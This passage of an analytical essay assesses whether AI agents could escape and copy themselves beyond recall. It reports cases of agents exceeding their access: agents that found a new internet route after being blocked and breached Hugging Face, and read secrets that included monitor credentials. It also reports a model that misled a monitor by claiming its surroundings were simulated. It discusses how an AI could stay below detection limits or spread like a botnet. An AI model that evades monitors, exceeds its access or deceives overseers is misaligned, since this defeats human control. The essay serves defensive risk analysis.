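Cutting off every task at the first odd sign would produce mostly false alarms, because odd signs are much more common than escapes. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, and its cut-off wrongly stops one in 10,000. It will stop ten harmless tasks a day, or 3,650 a year. If there are four real incidents a year, that is over 900 false alarms for each real one, even if the cut-off never misses. Staff who have restarted 900 harmless tasks will probably not check the next one carefully before restarting it.

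The first scan in Anthropic's search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts. A first scan is meant to be crude, and Claude sorted the results in a second scan. Seven runs proved to be serious. A cut-off triggered by the first scan alone would have interrupted work millions of times to stop those seven.

False alarms can also hinder the defence. When Hugging Face's investigators began analysing the attacker's commands with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish investigators from hackers. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines.

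A badly designed cut-off may itself do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed them on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended it that same week. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. A capable AI might instead stay just below a known limit. Sending its weights slowly enough to look like ordinary traffic would take longer, but it may well have the time.

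### What cut-offs fail to recognise

An automatic defence stops only what its designers built it to recognise. OpenAI blocked the agents' route to the internet in early July. The block worked as intended on that route, but the agents found another within two days.

Anthropic tested several newer defences on records of its own incidents. Its latest monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour. The safeguards it sells with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and a separate filter for autonomous work would have blocked two of them. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, which involved Mythos 5, because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

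OpenAI makes a similar claim for its own new monitoring, which it says would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both companies tested their defences on attacks they already knew about. The results show that machine-speed detection was possible in these cases, but they are much weaker evidence that it would catch an attack nobody has seen before.

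A cut-off also has to be something the system can't tamper with. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for sensors belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but an agent trying to stay hidden would have had an obvious reason to do so. The traffic limits that Anthropic places around its weights are less vulnerable if they run on separate equipment, because they keep the connection slow regardless of what a monitor detects.

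### Windows of hours and days

Real connection windows have been much longer than five seconds. Claude's unintended connections lasted through runs of 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI's agents were on the internet for days. If W in the escape inequality is 34 hours, a system that thinks no faster than a person could spend eight hours planning and 2.2 hours sending a terabyte over a 1 Gbit/s connection, and still have almost 24 hours to reach the weights and start the copy.

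To copy itself, an agent would still need access to its weights, somewhere to run them and a reason to try. No one has reported that any of the 2026 agents tried, and a lack of time can't explain why not. For these agents, the length of the connection was a weaker safeguard than the classic argument assumes, and the other obstacles mattered more.

Thinking speed could become important again if defences improve. A company that cuts its detection time from eleven days to an hour first closes off the slow routes, such as a weekend of trial and error or a transfer slow enough to avoid setting off an alarm. A system with only an hour to finish benefits much more from thinking quickly. The five-second race in the old stories therefore fits a well-defended company better than it fits OpenAI in July 2026, where the agents had eleven days and used nearly four of them before they ran a command on Hugging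 Face's machines.

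## Whether copies could be recalled

People who warn that an AI could copy itself beyond recall may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a copy of its files survives somewhere. A stronger one is that working copies keep running and making more copies, whatever people do to stop them. The strongest is that the surviving copies can do great harm.

The weakest claim is that a copy of the AI still exists somewhere, and a file on a hard disk in a drawer is enough to make it true. Copies that keep running also need chips, electricity and a way to replace any copies that people shut down. To do great harm, they must also be capable enough, or numerous enough, to overcome whatever protects their targets. The sixth premise of the escape argument requires running copies, and the extinction in Urban's story requires harmful ones, so proof that a file still exists supports neither.

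### Files that nobody can take back

Nobody has ever withdrawn a model's weights from circulation once the public had them. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing them. Hugging Face can delete the copy of a model it hosts, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

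LLaMA also shows that a file's survival may matter little. Its weights are still easy to find, but few people have a reason to run them, because much better models are free. A stored copy of a dangerous model would be more serious, because even if every running copy were shut down, someone could load the stored one years later.

### Conficker and the pace of clean-up

The best evidence about running copies comes from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that their hijackers control remotely. Conficker, a Windows worm, created one of the largest. It appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study by The Rendon Group for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites a security firm's January 2009 estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

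Each day, every machine infected with Conficker looked for instructions at a new list of 250 web addresses. The program's author could regain control by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, anti-virus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to block the addresses. A new version raised the number to 50,000 a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded.

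It made a few mistakes, which let the author update nearly a million machines. Some of the updated machines then displayed a fake anti-virus program, which close to a million people bought. The FBI and foreign police arrested several people over this fraud in 2011.

The Conficker Working Group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines, and its biggest failure to be not cleaning them. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reported well over six million infected machines in 2010. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found nearly a million still infected years after the attackers had abandoned them. Such totals are rough because researchers count internet addresses, and one machine may use several. Some countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these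 had no visible effect. Asghari told CIO, in *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, that the uncleaned machines "might remain infected forever".

In the median country, Asghari and colleagues found, the number of infected machines fell by 37 percent a year, which halves it about every 18 months. Whether a population of copies grows or shrinks depends on how this halving time compares with its doubling time:

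N = N₀ × 2^(t/T − t/H)

N₀ is the number of copies at the start, T is the time they would take to double if nobody removed any, and H is the time clean-up would take to halve them if they made no more. The number of copies grows if T is shorter than H. On machines as neglected as those Conficker infected, even copies that doubled once a year would become more numerous.

### Botnets that depend on a few servers

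Police have had more success against the servers that control a botnet. Emotet, which criminals used to install other malicious software, had infected more than 1.6 million devices. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over its several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to servers of their own, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They also sent the machines a file that cut them off from the botnet. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* quotes a participant as saying that the team had taken all the gang's backups and that recovery would be very hard.

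Emotet was back ten months later. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines for the gang, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. TrickBot had also survived a takedown, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 new victims in 149 countries after it. By March 2022 Emotet had about 130,000 machines, according to Black Lotus Labs' *What Global Network Visibility Reveals* (2022), or 8 percent of its earlier total. The police had removed the servers and most of the infections, but some of the gang were still free and had allies with a working botnet.

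Mirai, which at its peak controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices such as cameras and routers, came back through its code, which its creators published in 2016. They later pleaded guilty in a US court, but by then other people were building new botnets from it. One descendant, Aisuru, gave rise to Kimwolf, the network of more than two million devices that Zhou and Freeman used for their estimates. Similarly, punishing whoever leaks a model's weights would not bring them back.

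In January 2026, a security firm disclosed the flaw that Kimwolf was using to spread, which slowed the botnet somewhat, according to Krebs on Security (2026). In March, the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted the servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, CyberScoop reported. The four botnets included more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a man on suspicion of running Kimwolf (Krebs on Security).

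Some devices come with malicious software already installed. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced that Google and its partners had dismantled a botnet that a manufacturer had deliberately built into its products. The botnet contained more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The same month, CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reported that another botnet had returned on similar devices. Its previous version had infected more than ten million such devices by April 2025, and defenders had cut off over 500,000 of them from their control servers.

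Taking down the servers helps even if nobody cleans the infected devices, because an ordinary infected machine can do little new without instructions. That is why the last million computers infected with Conficker did so little harm. Taking down servers would also work against AI agents that depend on a model running elsewhere, such as those in Guan and colleagues' main experiment, but not against a replica, which can keep making plans without any server.

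### A botnet without an owner

Mozi, which appeared in 2019, has no central server. Each infected device, usually a router or video recorder, passes the program and its instructions directly to others. In late 2023 somebody sent out an update that shut the program down, and many observers called this a complete takedown. The update may have come from Mozi's creators or from the Chinese authorities.

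Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022. It survives because owners don't update their devices and sometimes connect more old ones. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 around September 2025.

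Half of individual infections last less than 10.5 hours, and the average is 49 hours, which corresponds to a halving time of about 34 hours. Mozi can replace its losses because a small program can be copied quickly. If a population of AI copies took three days to double, as assumed earlier for household devices, it would instead halve about every 2.7 days at the same loss rate. A model split across 15 such devices would lose one about every three hours.

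These conditions may be too harsh. Restarting a device often removes this kind of program, but a copy that could survive a restart would last much longer, as would one on a TV box that came with malicious software built in. Clean-up can still defeat a slow population without finding every copy, if it removes copies faster than the rest can replace them.

Mozi also has weak points. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 devices that stayed active throughout the measurements. They made up 0.02 percent of the network, but 71 percent of the other devices had listed at least one of them as a contact. Removing a few devices like these might damage the network more than removing thousands of others.

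A botnet can survive for years and still have very little computing power. If all 12,501 Mozi devices were as powerful as the television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's test, they could hold about 830 copies of the Gemma model. Together, the copies would generate about 325 tokens a second, less than half of what OpenAI's Ultrafast service can generate in a single conversation with a much better model.

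### Why an AI might be harder to remove

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade fears that a widely copied AI would be very hard to shut down. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, share this fear. They think a self-copying AI on household devices would be hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off. The Mozi botnet is a real example of this problem.

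Zhou and Freeman add that an AI could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, unlike ordinary malicious software. Fixing one flaw may stop an ordinary worm, but an AI could look for another. An AI that noticed people removing its copies might change its methods, whereas Mozi has been making the same attempts for years.

Borders would slow the response. The Emotet operation needed eight countries to act together against a few hundred servers that investigators had already identified. Palisade's chain of copies reached machines in four countries in less than three hours. If one government refused to help, copies there could spread abroad again after other countries had removed theirs.

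Governments would also have to work out who or what was attacking them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants acted as senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. This difficulty has already arisen in practice, when Hugging Face and OpenAI both spent days not knowing whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

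### What the copies would depend on

Large models need hardware that is hard to hide. A thousand copies of Kimi K2.6, at one byte per parameter, would need at least 13,000 chips, which would cost $650,000 to $1.3 million a day to rent. At up to 700 watts each, 13,000 chips would use up to about 9 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes, not counting cooling. Somebody would have to pay for this, or the copies would have to steal the computing power, which its owners would probably notice.

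If the copies rented their chips, defenders would need perhaps a few dozen cloud companies to close the accounts, whereas stopping a botnet of television boxes would need action from millions of households. The companies would still have to distinguish the copies from other customers who run large models around the clock. A company that failed to detect the copies might act only when payments stopped or someone complained.

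Moving the files could also reveal the copies. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who thinks that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be far too noticeable. O'Reilly expects that even moderate monitoring would make Palisade's results look much less frightening. Experts who spoke to Live Science made a similar objection.

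A well-monitored company would probably notice a download the size of an AI model, but companies that work with AI routinely download files that large, and hardly anybody monitors a television box at home. A small compressed model is also only about the size of a film.

Copies that keep the same weights also become outdated, as Leike pointed out. After a few years, defenders would be using much better models to look for them. This should limit what old copies can do to well-defended targets, but it may not stop them from surviving on devices that nobody updates. An agent could avoid becoming outdated by giving its notes to a newer public model.

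The harm that copies could do also depends on how well their targets are protected. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the optimistic view in a RAND paper that critical infrastructure could be protected even from a future superintelligence. If such protection worked, copies could run for years without endangering society as a whole. That is still only a hope, because the protection would have to work against attackers more capable than any that exist today, so escape remains a concern for now.

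### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers the worst case, in which an AI is spreading around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. It examines measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out in time. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding would reduce it tenfold. Data centres may be especially well shielded, so the pulse might ruin power grids and leave many of the AI's chips intact. The explosions would also look exactly like a first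 strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very difficult. The paper considers three ways of doing it:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that other networks use to reach them. Nearly all of them would have to do so at once, and many are outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could switch them off. These servers support the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be easier to arrange. But stored records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
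- Crews could disconnect the places where networks exchange traffic and the points where undersea cables come ashore. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

Any of these would seriously damage finance, public safety and industry without deleting any copies. People would then have to find the copies without using the internet. A shutdown would stop a model split between devices in different homes, because its parts could no longer exchange results. A copy on a single server would keep running, though it could no longer spread or coordinate with others.

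Vermeer's remaining option is to use AI against AI. One kind of program would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies and remove them. Defenders could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to run on whatever scattered devices it could find. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, similarly suggests that people may have to release defensive agents that act like white blood cells for the internet.

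Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. People may be unable to control a program that has enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI. Welchia is a simple precedent for this danger. Somebody released this worm in 2003 to remove another worm and install Microsoft's patch. It removed the other worm from many computers, but its own traffic disrupted networks.

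Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to solve the problem reliably, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore the top priority. This conclusion is persuasive for the AI Vermeer describes, which can survive without people to maintain its hardware and may be closely connected to important systems. It applies much less clearly to a population of weak copies on household devices. The paper also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify the target.

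### Large models, small models and those in between

Local measures work best for the largest models. Nolan notes that models with five trillion parameters or more have to run in data centres, where developers can more easily watch them and switch them off. If such a model escaped, its developer would no longer control the machines it ran on, but there would still be relatively few places to search. A government or company with its own chips could hide a copy, and even one copy could do a lot before it was found. But it would be hard to run thousands of copies without somebody noticing the chips, electricity or money they used.

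A small model can run on far more devices than a large one. The earlier BADBOX botnet alone included more than ten million devices, and nobody could inspect them all. Copies on television boxes might commit fraud for years, but they would be slow and easy to interrupt. It is hard to see how they could defeat people with better models and faster computers.

The hardest case for defenders may be a model of intermediate size. Qwen3.6 27B is about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second could run it at up to 74 tokens a second, 22 times as fast as a person talks. Running at higher precision on better hardware, this model broke into a machine and copied itself in a third of the Palisade runs in which it didn't refuse. Millions of people own suitable cards, and a copy running on one would use about as much electricity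 as a demanding game. Defenders could not search all these computers. Each copy would be fast enough to do more than send fraudulent emails, and may soon be capable enough.
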